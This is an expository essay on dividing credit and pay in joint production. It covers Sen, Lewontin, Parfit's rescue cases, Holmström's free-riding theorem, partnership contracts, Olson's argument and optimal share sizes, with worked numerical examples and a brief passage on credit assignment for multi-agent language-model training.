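In a 1982 essay quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), the economist Amartya Sen argued that marginal products are a consistent method of accounting only under special assumptions. Even then, he argued, they help in deciding how to use additional resources but do not show which resource produced which part of the output. Peter Bauer, whose book Sen was reviewing, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Sen had offered no criterion of his own for cases of joint production. The complaint is fair, since the proceeds have to go to someone,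 but the lack of another criterion does not mean that marginal products show who produced what.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Sen's objection leaves open whether a better measure could find the size of each contribution. Mill thought there was nothing to find when two causes are both indispensable. We can test this on his own example, five times six making thirty. Reducing the five by one lowers the product by 6, while reducing the six by one lowers it by 5, so a unit of the five seems to contribute more. Reducing either number by one per cent lowers the product by the same amount, which suggests that they contribute equally. If we use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the six gets 53 per cent of the credit and the five gets 47. Nothing about the multiplication favours one of these methods over the others.

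The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about people in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article. He observed that if two men lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares the mortar for the other, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. He concluded that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of a single result each one caused.

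Instead of asking how much of one plant's height is due to water, scientists often ask how much of the variation in height among many plants is due to differences in water. Lewontin argued that this does not answer the original question. Suppose a plant's growth is the amount of water it gets times the amount of fertiliser. In a field where plants get different amounts of water but the same fertiliser, water accounts for all the variation, although nothing would grow without fertiliser. In a field where only the fertiliser differs, fertiliser accounts for all the variation, even though the biology is the same.

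Removing one source of variation does not always reduce the total variation either. If plants get 5 or 15 units of water and 5 or 10 of fertiliser, with all four combinations equally common, the variance of growth (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 2,190. If every plant gets 10 units of fertiliser, the variance rises to 2,500, because water makes more difference where there is plenty of fertiliser. A company that compared many mixers and bricklayers would likewise learn how its workers vary, which may be useful, but not how much of a particular wall each man built.

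The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), discussed the limits of this objection. If gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, each would produce a definite acceleration by itself, and the actual acceleration is the sum of the two, so we can say how much each force contributed. Ann's team is partly like this. She can earn 10 alone, and nobody has reason to dispute that this part is hers. The argument that there is no fact about how much each person contributed concerns the other 80, which exists only because people worked together.

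One can accept all this and still divide the 80. Shipping law has long had a rule for when a captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship. Everyone with property on board shares the loss in proportion to the value of what was saved for them, even though they did not cause it. The rule is justified because owners could agree to it before they know whose cargo will go, and because it leaves the captain free to throw out whatever is heaviest. A rule for dividing credit can be justified on similar grounds, even if it does not measure how much of the output each person produced.

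Still, we can show that some rules are bad without appealing to hidden facts. One such rule scales marginal contributions down in proportion until they add up to the output. Dividing 90 in the proportions 90 : 80 : 60 gives Ann 35.2, Ben 31.3 and Cho 23.5. Now suppose that Ann also writes a novel alone and earns 70 from it. If the three apply the rule to their combined income of 160, the proportions become 160 : 80 : 60, and Ben's share rises to 42.7 and Cho's to 32. Together, Ben and Cho gain about 20 from a book they did not help write. The rule also gives no answer when there are more helpers than the job needs, because the marginal contributions are then all zero. The Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions over the possible orders of joining, avoids both faults.

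### Four rescuers and a fifth

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) showed what goes wrong when people use a division of the result to decide what to do. In one of his cases, floodwater threatens a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform, and four people are ready to do so. A fifth could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly.

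Suppose four people on a platform can save a hundred lives, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If the fifth joins, an equal share of the total is 20 lives each. Since 20 is more than 10, someone who compares shares will join, and ten people will die needlessly. The fifth rescuer's marginal contribution on the platform is zero, so the right comparison is between 110 survivors if the fifth goes elsewhere and 100 if the fifth joins.

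Parfit considers repairing the idea of shares. When a fifth person joins, the share of each of the other four falls from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20. Subtracting that loss from the newcomer's own share of 20 gives zero. That is the right answer here, but the repair fails in another case, where only four people can reach the platform and one of them could save fifty others alone. Her share on the platform would be 25, so under this rule she would leave to save the fifty, and a hundred people would die. A second repair adds the change her presence makes to the others' shares. Without her they save nobody, and with her they have 25 each, so she gets credit for 25 + 75 = 100.

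The same repairs work for any rule that divides the whole total, equally or otherwise. Someone's share, plus the change their presence makes to everyone else's shares, equals the total with them minus the total without them, so a fully corrected share is just a marginal contribution. Parfit accepts that each of the four therefore saves a hundred lives, though not alone, and that these credits add up to 400. He sees no objection in this, because the credits are not meant to divide the miners among the rescuers.

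A similar mistake can cost a business money. Suppose the game team splits its 90 equally and someone offers Cho 50 for a different job over the same months. She would leave, because 50 is more than her share of 30. The team would lose 60 while she earned only 50 elsewhere, so all three could have been better off if the other two had raised her pay.

A person's marginal contribution is the right guide to what they should do only if they are right about what the others will do. Suppose five people are on the platform when four would be enough. Together they save a hundred lives, but no one of them makes any difference. If each could instead save ten other people elsewhere, the best plan is for exactly one to leave, which saves 110. If all five decide they aren't needed and leave, they save only fifty.

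Parfit answers that an act can be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people, even if it benefits nobody by itself. This makes it hard to say which set counts. He proposes the smallest group whose members could all have acted differently and thereby prevented the benefit, but any two of the five people on the platform form such a group, so there are ten. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection from the philosopher Ben Eggleston, who thinks Parfit lets mere participation matter, contrary to his own reasons for rejecting shares of the total. The objection has force if membership of the group is supposed to give the fifth person a reason to stay on the platform while ten others drown, but much less if the point is that the five should agree on who goes. Parfit also says in the chapter that people should ask what their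 group could achieve, and persuade the others if they can.

Marginal contribution is the right measure for choosing where to work, given the best available estimate of what others will do. It is useless for dividing the output, because people's marginal contributions need not add up to the total. Dividing the output requires a rule whose shares do add up, but those shares are a poor guide to where anyone should work.

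### Paying everyone their full marginal contribution

Paying each person their full marginal contribution would give everyone an incentive to make the right choice, because their pay would rise and fall by exactly as much as the team's output. Cho would turn down the offer of 50, because she would be earning 60. But the three payments would total 230 and the game earns 90, so someone would have to provide another 140.

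The team cannot raise the 140 itself, because any money that Ann puts towards Cho's pay comes out of her own, and she then no longer receives the full 90. The money has to come from outside, and an owner whose only income is the game would lose that amount. A government might pay if the project benefits people who do not buy it, but those benefits would then belong in the output, and the marginal contributions would be larger still. The owner could instead collect 140 from the three in advance as fixed fees, but would then gain 120 if Cho did no work, which is a poor incentive for the person running the project.

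Wicksteed described an input's share as what its owner can insist on by threatening to withdraw it. When the input is one hour of labour among thousands, the firm would lose little without it and can meet every such claim. The team would lose 90 without Ann, 80 without Ben and 60 without Cho, and it cannot meet all three claims at once. When contributors are substitutes, their claims add up to less than the output. The two architects can together insist on 10 at most, which leaves the town with 90.

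In machine learning, credit is used to train each program to do more or less of what it just did. It is not a share of the team's reward, so the credits need not add up to that reward. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards*, which give each program the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had without it, or with a default action in place of its own. The subtracted part does not depend on what the program did, so any change that raises its own reward raises the team's by the same amount. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that acts as a planner and as several workers that search for answers to hard questions. The method scores each worker by masking its part of the record and checking whether the final answer is still correct, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1. (The method has "Shapley" in its name but removes workers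 only from the full team.) The planner receives a scaled average of the workers' positive credits. On one set of questions, accuracy was 47.0 per cent without such credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both, so the two kinds of credit were complements. Even after training, about 83 per cent of the workers' calls earned zero. Some were surely useless, but a worker also gets zero when another has found the same fact, like each of the five people on the platform, or when the answer would have been wrong anyway. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose credits that do add up to the team's score, calculated by replaying the task with different subsets of the programs. They ran no experiments, so it is an open question whether such credits would train teams better.

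## Fixed shares and the incentive to contribute

Most teams have no outsider to top up their pay, so the members' pay has to come out of what they produce. Fixed shares are the simplest way to divide it, but they allow free riding, as the two loaders' half shares did. Holmström's 1982 theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, no other way of dividing the revenue solves the problem either.

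### Holmström's theorem

Suppose n people choose efforts a₁, …, aₙ, which produce output x. As before, vᵢ(aᵢ) is the cost of person i's effort and sᵢ(x) is that person's pay. The theorem assumes that:

- effort is hidden, so pay can depend only on output, and output depends only on effort, not on luck;
- payments add up to the output at every level of output, not just the level the team hopes for;
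- output and costs are smooth, so they change without jumps or kinks as effort changes, and more effort always adds output;
- the efforts that maximise the surplus are interior, so everyone could do a little more or a little less;
- people care only about money and effort, and do not mind risk.

If there are at least two people, no pay rule then makes the surplus-maximising efforts an equilibrium.

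The surplus is largest when a little more effort from any person adds as much to output as it costs, so ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). When the pay rule is also smooth, person i gets only a fraction sᵢ′(x) of the extra output and therefore stops where sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ). Both equations can hold for everyone only if each sᵢ′(x) = 1, so that each person receives the whole of every extra dollar. But if the payments always add up to x, they rise by one dollar in total when x does, so the slopes sᵢ′(x) add up to 1, not the n required for the surplus to be largest.

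Border labels this a fake proof because it doesn't cover pay rules with jumps, such as a bonus that starts at a certain output. His full proof does. Suppose output falls short of the best level by a small amount ε, which any one person could have caused by easing off. Near the best level, the effort that produces the last ε of output costs about ε, so each person would save about ε by easing off. To deter all n of them, the rule must cut each person's pay by at least that much, or nε in total. But output has fallen by only ε, so a balanced rule can cut total pay by only ε. The two loaders faced the same problem, because their losses had to total 100 dollars and the load's value fell by only 80.

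### Output as a product of efforts

The theorem shows that the team falls short of the best result but not by how much. The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the output function. Suppose that n people choose efforts between 0 and 1, that output is k · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ, where k is the value of the project if everyone gives full effort, and that effort a costs a²/2. The output function is Kremer's O-ring function with effort in place of skill.

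Full effort costs n/2 in total, so it is worth its cost when k exceeds n/2. Partial effort is never better. Equal efforts minimize the total cost of any given output, and if everyone chooses effort a, the surplus is a²(k·aⁿ⁻² − n/2). The term in parentheses never falls as a rises, so if the surplus is positive at any effort level, it is largest at full effort.

Now divide the output equally. If the others give full effort, each unit of a person's own effort earns k/n, and the last unit costs 1. Full effort is therefore an equilibrium only if k is at least n. (Even then, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody works.)

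Below that threshold, effort collapses. With three people and k = 2, full effort would yield a surplus of 0.5, or one sixth each. But each person receives only a third of the 2 units of output that a unit of effort adds, and so reduces effort to 0.67. With the others also at 0.67, a unit of effort adds only 2 × 0.67² = 0.89 to output. Effort therefore falls to a third of this, 0.30, then to 0.06, and soon to almost zero.

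No other balanced rule does better, as long as everyone settles on a definite level of effort. If anyone does nothing, output is zero, so the others do nothing too. Now suppose an equilibrium has positive effort from everyone and output x. Anyone who cuts their effort by one per cent reduces output by one per cent and saves about one per cent of aᵢ². As before, the rule must deter all of them with a total pay cut of only one per cent of x, so x must be at least a₁² + … + aₙ². Write P for the product of the efforts, so that x = kP. The average of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so the sum of the squares is at least n · P^(2/n). Dividing by P shows that k is at least n · P^(2/n − 1), which is at least n because P is at most 1.

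If k lies between n/2 and n, the project is worth doing, but a team that divides all its revenue will not do it. Such a team will do the project only if it is worth at least twice what it costs. Holmström's theorem does not strictly cover this example, because the best effort is the highest one possible. This is why shares can work when k is large. At full effort, each person's last unit of effort adds k to output and costs only 1, so they can be paid less than the whole of what they add and still be willing to make that effort.

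By comparison, when a team's output is the sum of separate contributions, (k/n)(a₁ + … + aₙ) with k no larger than n, a unit of effort adds k/n to output, so the best effort is k/n. With equal shares, each person earns only k/n² per unit of effort, and so chooses 1/n of the best effort. This is a serious loss, but effort does not collapse, because the reward for working doesn't depend on what the others do.

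### Where fixed shares support the best effort

Suppose output is still k times the product of the efforts, but costs are linear, so that half the effort costs half as much. Let cᵢ be person i's cost of full effort, and let C be the total of these costs. Give each person the share cᵢ/C of the output. If the others give full effort, person i earns k · cᵢ/C per unit of effort at a cost of cᵢ, so full effort is worthwhile for everyone whenever k is at least C. For example, if a project is worth 120 and full effort costs three people 20, 30 and 50, they receive 24, 36 and 60, and none of them gains by working less.

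Again, the best effort is the highest one possible, so the theorem does not apply. To deter a one per cent cut in effort, the rule must reduce each contributor's pay by at least one per cent of their cost. The smallest such reductions total one per cent of C, and output falls by one per cent of k, so a balanced rule can make them whenever the project is worth its cost. With the cost a²/2, the last one per cent of effort costs twice as much as the average one per cent, so the project had to be worth twice its cost.

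Linear costs alone do not ensure that a fixed share gives people enough incentive to contribute. If three packers fill separate boxes and each box adds 30 dollars to revenue and costs 20 dollars in effort, a one-third share pays 10 dollars a box and nobody packs. If the project's value is instead the product of everyone's efforts, someone who cuts their effort by one per cent reduces the value of the whole project by one per cent, not just the value of their own part.

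Fixed shares can also lead everyone to choose the best effort when output follows the weakest link, even if costs are curved. Let output be k times the smallest effort. It is best for everyone to choose the same effort e, at the level where their marginal costs vᵢ′(e) add up to k. If each person's share is vᵢ′(e)/k, the shares add up to one. Someone who falls below e then loses as much pay as they save in effort at the margin, and someone who goes above e earns no more. Krogh Hvide (1997), in *Complementary Teams, Linear Sharing Rules and Uncertainty*, credits this result to Legros and Matthews and to Vislie.

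The table compares these cases for three people who share equally. In every row, full effort from everyone produces 2 and costs each person 0.5.

| Output | Cost of effort a | Best effort | Best surplus | Highest effort that equal shares support | Surplus at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2abc | a²/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| ⅔(a + b + c) | a²/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 2 · min(a, b, c) | a²/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
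| 2abc | a/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

The first and third output functions are identical when each person either works fully or does nothing, but they give opposite results. Under the minimum, output drops by the same amount whether one person or all three ease off by one per cent. If each person's pay falls by their share of that drop, the three pay cuts together account for the full effect of easing off together. With a smooth output function, that effect is the sum of three separate effects, and the revenue can cover only one of them.

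### Outputs that clear someone of blame

*Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1992) gives the exact condition under which a partnership that divides all its output can reach the best result. *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring* (Miller, 1997) restates it. The condition applies to every output y that each partner could have caused alone by departing from the best effort. For each such y, every partner has a cost, which is the cost of the effort that partner would have made if they had been the one who caused it. The best efforts can be an equilibrium only if y minus the sum of these costs is never greater than the best surplus.

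If the loaders' output is worth 40 dollars, one man rested, and resting cost him nothing. Subtracting that zero cost for each man who could have rested gives 40 − 0 − 0 = 40, which exceeds the best surplus of 20, so no balanced rule works. If a day's loading cost each man 35 dollars instead of 50, the best surplus would be 50, and half shares would keep both men at work. Smooth partnerships with interior choices always fail the condition. If one partner slacks and output falls from its best level by a small amount ε, his cost falls by about ε. Subtracting this reduced cost for each of the n partners who could have slacked gives a result that exceeds the best surplus by about (n − 1)ε.

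The condition only concerns outputs that every partner could have caused. If one partner could not have caused an output, the contract can take money from the others and give it to that partner. Suppose the stronger loader can load 45 dollars' worth alone and the weaker one only 40. A load of 45 means the weaker man rested, so the contract can give all the money to the stronger man. Likewise, it can give all the money from a load of 40 to the weaker man. A man who rests now gets nothing, while a man who works clears 10 dollars. The 5-dollar difference between what the two men can load alone is enough to solve the problem.

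Legros and Matthews show that almost every partnership whose members choose from a finite list of efforts can reach full efficiency, but the result depends on strict conditions. If the stronger man can also ease off slightly, he can bring the load down to any value he likes, including the one his partner's slacking would produce. The parties must also measure the load without error and know exactly what each man can do alone.

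When partners cannot reach full efficiency, they can often get close if one of them is deliberately unreliable. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) gives an example with two partners, a man and a woman, whose output is the sum of their efforts. Each can choose any effort a from 0 to 2 at a cost of a²/2, so the surplus is highest, at 1, when both choose 1. In a simplified version of the scheme, the woman always chooses 1, and the man does too, except that he does nothing one time in a hundred, at random. If she eases off while he is idle, output falls below 1. He cannot cause this alone, because her effort of 1 is enough to keep output at 1. The contract can therefore make her pay him a large fine whenever output is below 1. For higher outputs, it pays him just enough extra to cover the cost of his effort, so he is indifferent between working and idling.

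The man's idleness reduces the partnership's surplus by only half a per cent. But since the woman would face the fine only one time in a hundred, it must be about 25 to deter her, over twelve times the partnership's best output. If he is idle one time in a thousand, the fine must be about 250. She never pays the fine in equilibrium, but it deters her only if she could pay it. Legros and Matthews prove that a large class of partnerships can come close to efficiency in this way, limited only by how much the partners can pay. Legros concluded that economists could no longer explain firms with outside owners simply by claiming that partnerships are inefficient. That conclusion is too strong if partners have only ordinary savings. This particular scheme also fails when output is the product of efforts, because output is then zero whenever one partner is idle, whatever the other does.

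Luck makes this harder, since a low output may be nobody's fault. In *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet review conditions under which partners whose output is partly random can still achieve efficient or nearly efficient effort, either through payments among themselves or by working together repeatedly.

### Group bonuses and the outsider who keeps the rest

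The simplest solution is to give up budget balance and pay bonuses only for the best output, as the freight company does with the two loaders. In the product example with three people and k = 2, bonuses of 0.6 each support full effort, although no balanced rule supports any effort. The bonuses can also be 0.67 each, which uses up the whole output, so the team forfeits output only when it fails.

But forfeiting is hard to commit to. If the three people narrowly miss the target and produce 1.9, they would all rather share it than lose it. If they expect to share it, the threat of losing it won't motivate them to meet the target. So they need an outsider who has a right to the forfeited output and will insist on it. Holmström saw this as a reason firms with outside owners may do better than partnerships.

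Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) pointed out in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that an outsider who profits from failure may also cause it. The freight company makes 10 dollars from a full load after paying each loader his 55. It could secretly offer one man 10 dollars to rest, and he would accept because he clears only 5 by working. The company would then keep a load worth 40 dollars and have 30 left after the bribe, while the other man would have worked for nothing. Higher bonuses do not help, because each extra dollar of bonus raises the necessary bribe by one dollar but reduces the company's profit from a full load by two. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this to explain why firms use such schemes less than supervision, even though supervision costs money. The scheme needs an outsider who has a reputation to protect or who cannot make private deals with the workers. Bad luck is a further problem,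 since one late delivery could cost a hard-working team all its pay.

*Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams* considers another arrangement, in which an outsider collects a fixed fee from every member, takes the output and pays each of them its full value. Everyone then has the right incentive, but the outsider loses money whenever the team does well, which is the same temptation in a stronger form. *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams* also finds that a member who takes on the outsider's role will stop working. With three members and the additive output in the table, the team still gains, because the other two work at the best level and produce a surplus of 0.44, compared with 0.37 under equal shares. When output is the product of the members' efforts, one idle member reduces it to zero. This fits the general finding that stronger cross-effects between efforts favour ordinary sharing.

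### Lotteries for people who dislike risk

Risk usually makes incentives more expensive, but Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, used it to motivate team members. A balanced rule cannot take money from everyone at once, but it can make risk-averse members all worse off by turning their pay into a gamble. If output is too low, his "scapegoat" contract fines one randomly chosen member and divides the fine among the others, while his "massacre" contract makes everyone pay except one randomly chosen member, who receives everything.

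With two people, the contracts are the same. Suppose the loaders share a full load equally, but after a load of 40 dollars they toss a coin, and the winner keeps the 40 dollars and collects another 200 from the loser. The winner has 240 and the loser −200, so the payments still add up to 40. A man who rests gets 20 dollars on average from this toss, while a man who works clears 10 dollars for certain. Someone who doesn't mind risk would rest, but most people would prefer the certain 10 dollars. Rasmusen proves that such a contract exists if the members are averse enough to risk or can pay large enough fines. He also proves that the massacre contract works whenever any balanced contract does, because it is the riskiest gamble the team can set up.

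Rasmusen's lottery needs no outsider, so nobody has an interest in the team's failure before the draw. He names several practical weaknesses. If output depends on luck, the team will sometimes hold the lottery even though everyone worked. After a bad result but before the draw, everyone would prefer to call the lottery off, so the team should hold it before the result is known. There may also be other equilibria in which several people ease off. As with the near-efficient partnerships, the fines work only if people can pay them.

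### Better information about who did what

The solutions so far use only a single measure of output, but people often know something about one another's work. In Miller's model, there are at least three partners, and one of them sees what at least one other does and reports whether they slacked. If output is too low and the observer reported slacking, the partners he watched get nothing. If output is too low and he reported none, the partners he did not watch get nothing. The rest of the output goes to the other group, so the budget balances. The observer loses his own ordinary share whenever output is too low, so he has reason to work too. This gives the best result without an outsider or large fines. But the observer loses nothing by making a false accusation when output is on target, so the scheme relies on his having no grudges and taking no bribes.

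A second measure of the result can do the same job. Battaglini (2006), in *Joint production in teams*, lets output have m dimensions, such as quantity, quality and punctuality, and lets each person choose several kinds of effort. He shows that a balanced rule without large fines can support the best efforts in all but exceptional cases if and only if

(total number of kinds of effort, over all n people) / (n − 1) < m.

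If each of n people chooses only how hard to work, the number of measures must exceed n/(n − 1). One measure is therefore never enough. Two are enough for three or more people, but two people need three. If three people each divide their time among three tasks, they need five measures.

We can understand the condition by asking who could have caused a given result. A member acting alone can change the results only in certain combinations. If Ben draws badly, the computer game gets poor reviews and sells less, but if Cho neglects the marketing, only sales fall. With enough measures, almost any disappointing result rules out at least one member as the sole cause, and that member can receive what the others forfeit. As in the example of the 45-dollar load, this requires precise measurement and exact knowledge of how each person's effort affects each measure. This is a good argument for collecting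 more information about joint work, but few teams could write the contract.

### Why teams use plain fixed shares

Plain shares are nevertheless common. Legros cites a 1980s count of more than 400,000 profit-sharing plans in the United States, covering 22 million employees, about a fifth of the labour force. One reason is that more complicated rules may do no better.

Iwata, in *Team production and constant share*, proves that if output and costs are smooth, any efforts that are an equilibrium under some balanced rule are also an equilibrium under fixed shares. Suppose one partner receives 40 per cent of the first 100 dollars of revenue and 70 per cent of the rest, and the partnership earns 150 dollars. Only the 70 per cent affects how hard she works, and only the remaining 30 per cent affects her partner. Fixed shares of 70 and 30 per cent would therefore support the same efforts. They would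 give her 105 dollars instead of 75, but the partners can correct that by agreeing in advance that she will pay her partner a fixed 30 dollars. In general, person i's fixed share is the marginal cost of their effort divided by its marginal product, and these fractions must add up to one because the budget balances. Iwata's result requires diminishing returns to each person's own effort and people who do not mind risk, so it does not conflict with Rasmusen's. The result does not determine which shares the team should choose.

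Another reason is that fixed shares are hard to game. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far from the target near the end of the month, she may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month's target, and she may do the same once she has reached the current one. If she earns a fixed fraction of her sales, one more sale is worth the same to her at any time. Holmström also mentions a 1978 paper by Hurwicz and Shapiro, which showed that an even split between landlord and tenant can give the best worst-case result.

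*Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) applies the worst-case approach to teams. The contract's designer knows only some of what the members can do and wants the best guaranteed result whatever else may be possible. An earlier version (Dai and Toikka, 2017) gives the example of a contest in which a bonus goes to whichever of two workers produces more. Each may have some way of winning at the other's expense that takes no effort, such as claiming credit for the other's work. If both do this, they may produce nothing. A contract avoids this danger only if the members' pay always rises and falls together. If the payments must also add up to the output, each member's pay has to be a fixed share of it. Free riding remains, so the contract guarantees a positive surplus only if the work that the designer knows about is productive enough. The argument is strong for a partnership that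 cannot foresee its work, but weaker for people who load the same truck every day and know all the ways to cheat.

Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, assumes that people know the average output their efforts produce but not how much output varies. Suppose the average is 50 and an output of 100 earns a bonus of 10. If output is always 50, nobody gets the bonus, but if it is 0 half the time and 100 the other half, the average bonus is 5. A 10 per cent share is worth 5 on average in both cases. Now take a team whose output is zero if any member does nothing, as in the product example. Unless every member's pay is linear, meaning a fixed sum plus a fixed share of output, the only efforts that are an equilibrium however output varies around its average are zero for everyone. Real teams usually have some idea how much their results vary, so a bonus would not necessarily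 make them stop working. But a team whose members all depend on one another can be sure of the effect of its pay rule only if that rule is linear.

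## How large each share should be when efforts are complements

How large each fixed share should be depends on how easily one member's effort can replace another's. It also depends on the aim, because the shares that maximize total surplus often don't maximize an owner's profit.

### Olson's case for concentrating the stake

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, considered groups whose members want something that everyone enjoys once anyone has provided it, such as a cut in property taxes. Each member pays for more of it only as long as another dollar brings that member at least a dollar of benefit. The member with the largest stake therefore buys the most, and nobody else then has a reason to add anything. Olson concluded that groups with unequal stakes come closer to the best amount than groups of equals, but that the member with the largest stake bears a disproportionate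 part of the cost. He called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Suppose two landowners lobby for a tax cut. If they spend T thousand dollars in total, the cut is worth 20√T thousand dollars to them together. An owner who gets a fraction λ of the benefit wants total spending to reach 100λ² thousand dollars, because at that point one more dollar of spending brings that owner exactly one dollar. The best total for the two together is 100 thousand dollars, which gives a surplus of 100 thousand dollars.

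Suppose instead that two farmers maintain an irrigation channel whose value is 20√m, where m is the smaller of the two amounts they spend. A farmer with share λ will match the other's spending up to 100λ², so the farmer with the smaller share sets the limit. The surplus is largest, at 50, when each spends 25. The table assumes that the farmers reach the highest level of spending both will support.

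| Shares | Total spent on lobbying | Surplus from lobbying | Spent by each farmer | Surplus from the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 per cent | 25 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 80 and 20 per cent | 64 | 96 | 4 | 32 |
| 100 per cent and nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The lobbyists' case supports Olson's claim. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent, the larger owner pays for all the lobbying and gains 64 after costs, while the smaller one gains 32 without paying anything. For the farmers, the same inequality is harmful, because the large farmer cannot do the small farmer's part. In 1983, Hirshleifer used examples to show that Olson's conclusion depends heavily on contributions being perfect substitutes.

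### The elasticity at which equal shares become best

Ray and colleagues worked out the cases between these extremes. Their n members are identical except for their shares λ₁, …, λₙ, which add up to one. Each unit of effort costs one dollar, and output is

Y = (e₁ʳ + … + eₙʳ)^(s/r),

where eᵢ is member i's effort and s lies between 0 and 1, so that doubling every effort less than doubles output. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − r). Each member works until λᵢ · ∂Y/∂eᵢ = 1, and solving these equations together gives the equilibrium

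eᵢ = λᵢ^σ · s^(1/(1−s)) · L^((s−r)/(r(1−s))), where L = λ₁^(σ−1) + … + λₙ^(σ−1).

Only the factor λᵢ^σ differs between members. A member with four times the share of another therefore works four times as hard if the elasticity is one, sixteen times as hard if it is two and sixty-four times as hard if it is three. (When the elasticity is one or less, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody works, which Ray and colleagues set aside.)

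They proved that equal shares give the largest surplus whenever the elasticity is two or less. In that range, moving part of a larger share to someone with a smaller one raises the surplus as long as the transfer narrows the gap.

The borderline case shows why. With an elasticity of two and s = ½, two members' output is 20√a + 20√b, on the same scale as in the lobbying example. A member with share λ chooses an effort of 100λ² and produces 200λ. Output is 200 however the two divide it, because their shares add up to one. But their total effort is 100 times the sum of the squared shares. It is 50 with equal shares, 68 with shares of 80 and 20 per cent, and 100 if one member gets everything. At lower elasticities, unequal shares also reduce output.

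In that example, the two members' contributions are separate, so their efforts are not complements, yet equal shares are best. Unequal shares can also be best when efforts are complements. With s = 0.9 and r = 0.8, each member's effort raises the return to the other's, but the elasticity of substitution is five. In a two-member team, giving one member everything then produces about twenty times the surplus of an equal split. In this model, the best shares depend on how well one person's effort can replace another's, which positive cross-effects alone do not determine.

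The next table gives the surplus for three potential members, with s = ½ and the same scale.

| Elasticity | One has everything | Two have half each | Three have a third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 100 | 75 | 56 |
| 4 | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 106 | 96 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 167 |

At an elasticity of three, giving two members half each and the third nothing is better than including all three. Ray and colleagues proved that for any elasticity above two, equal shares stop being best once the group is large enough. They could not describe the best division completely, but they showed that it has at most two different positive shares, and that if there are two, only one person gets the smaller. Their simulations suggest that the best division usually splits the output equally among some of the members and leaves out the rest. In some cases it is an unequal split between two people.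 Giving one person everything was best only above an elasticity that ranged from about 2.9 to 4.5, depending on s.

So inequality helps only when people can replace one another quite easily. Ray and colleagues cite several studies of irrigation schemes in developing countries, which concluded that more unequal landholdings tend to reduce overall maintenance, although the larger farmers do more. This fits the farmers' example, but villages with unequal landholdings may also differ in other ways that affect maintenance.

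### Rising costs of effort

Olson's argument also depends on the cost of each extra unit of effort rising slowly. This is reasonable when people contribute money, since the hundredth dollar costs the giver about as much as the first, but less so when they contribute hours of work. Suppose two people's output is 10(a + b), where a and b are their efforts, which makes the efforts perfect substitutes, and each person's effort e costs e²/2. Someone with share λ then chooses an effort of 10λ. The two efforts add up to 10 however the shares are divided, so output is always 100. But the total cost is 25 with equal shares and 50 if one person has everything, leaving surpluses of 75 and 50.

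Ray and colleagues handle the general case by measuring each person's contribution by its cost instead of by effort. If effort e costs e^b, with b greater than 1, this replaces r with r/b and makes people harder to substitute for one another. Equal shares are then best up to an elasticity of 2/(2 − b), which is 4 when b = 1.5. This threshold grows without limit as b approaches 2, so with quadratic costs equal shares are best at every elasticity.

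All these results apply to equally productive members who divide the whole output and aim to maximize total surplus. An owner who keeps part of the revenue has a different aim.

### The balance condition

Dasaratha and colleagues study an owner who can observe only a project's outcome. In the simplest version, the project succeeds or fails, and the probability of success rises with the team's performance Y, which depends on everyone's effort. The owner promises member i a payment τᵢ if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, which works like a fixed share of the proceeds. To maximize expected profit, the owner must get the best performance for any given total of payments.

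Their main result is that, under the best contract, the following product is the same for every member who gets any pay:

productivity × centrality × responsiveness.

In symbols,

(∂Y/∂aᵢ) · cᵢ · uᵢ′(τᵢ) / Cᵢ″(aᵢ) = K for every paid member i.

*Productivity*, ∂Y/∂aᵢ, is how much a little more effort from member i improves performance while everyone else's effort stays the same. *Responsiveness* is how readily member i works harder for extra money. It is high if another dollar gives that member a lot of extra satisfaction (a large uᵢ′) and if the cost of each further unit of effort rises slowly (a small Cᵢ″).

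*Centrality*, cᵢ, is the total improvement in performance after member i gets a reason to work a little harder and everyone has adjusted. Suppose one more unit of effort from either of two people improves performance by 1, and each responds to an extra unit from the other by adding half a unit. If the owner induces one of them to add a unit, the other adds a half, the first then adds a further quarter, and so on. The total improvement is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so each person's centrality is twice their productivity of 1. In larger teams, the sum includes every chain of people through whom the effect can travel. If efforts are substitutes, the responses are negative and centrality can be lower than productivity.

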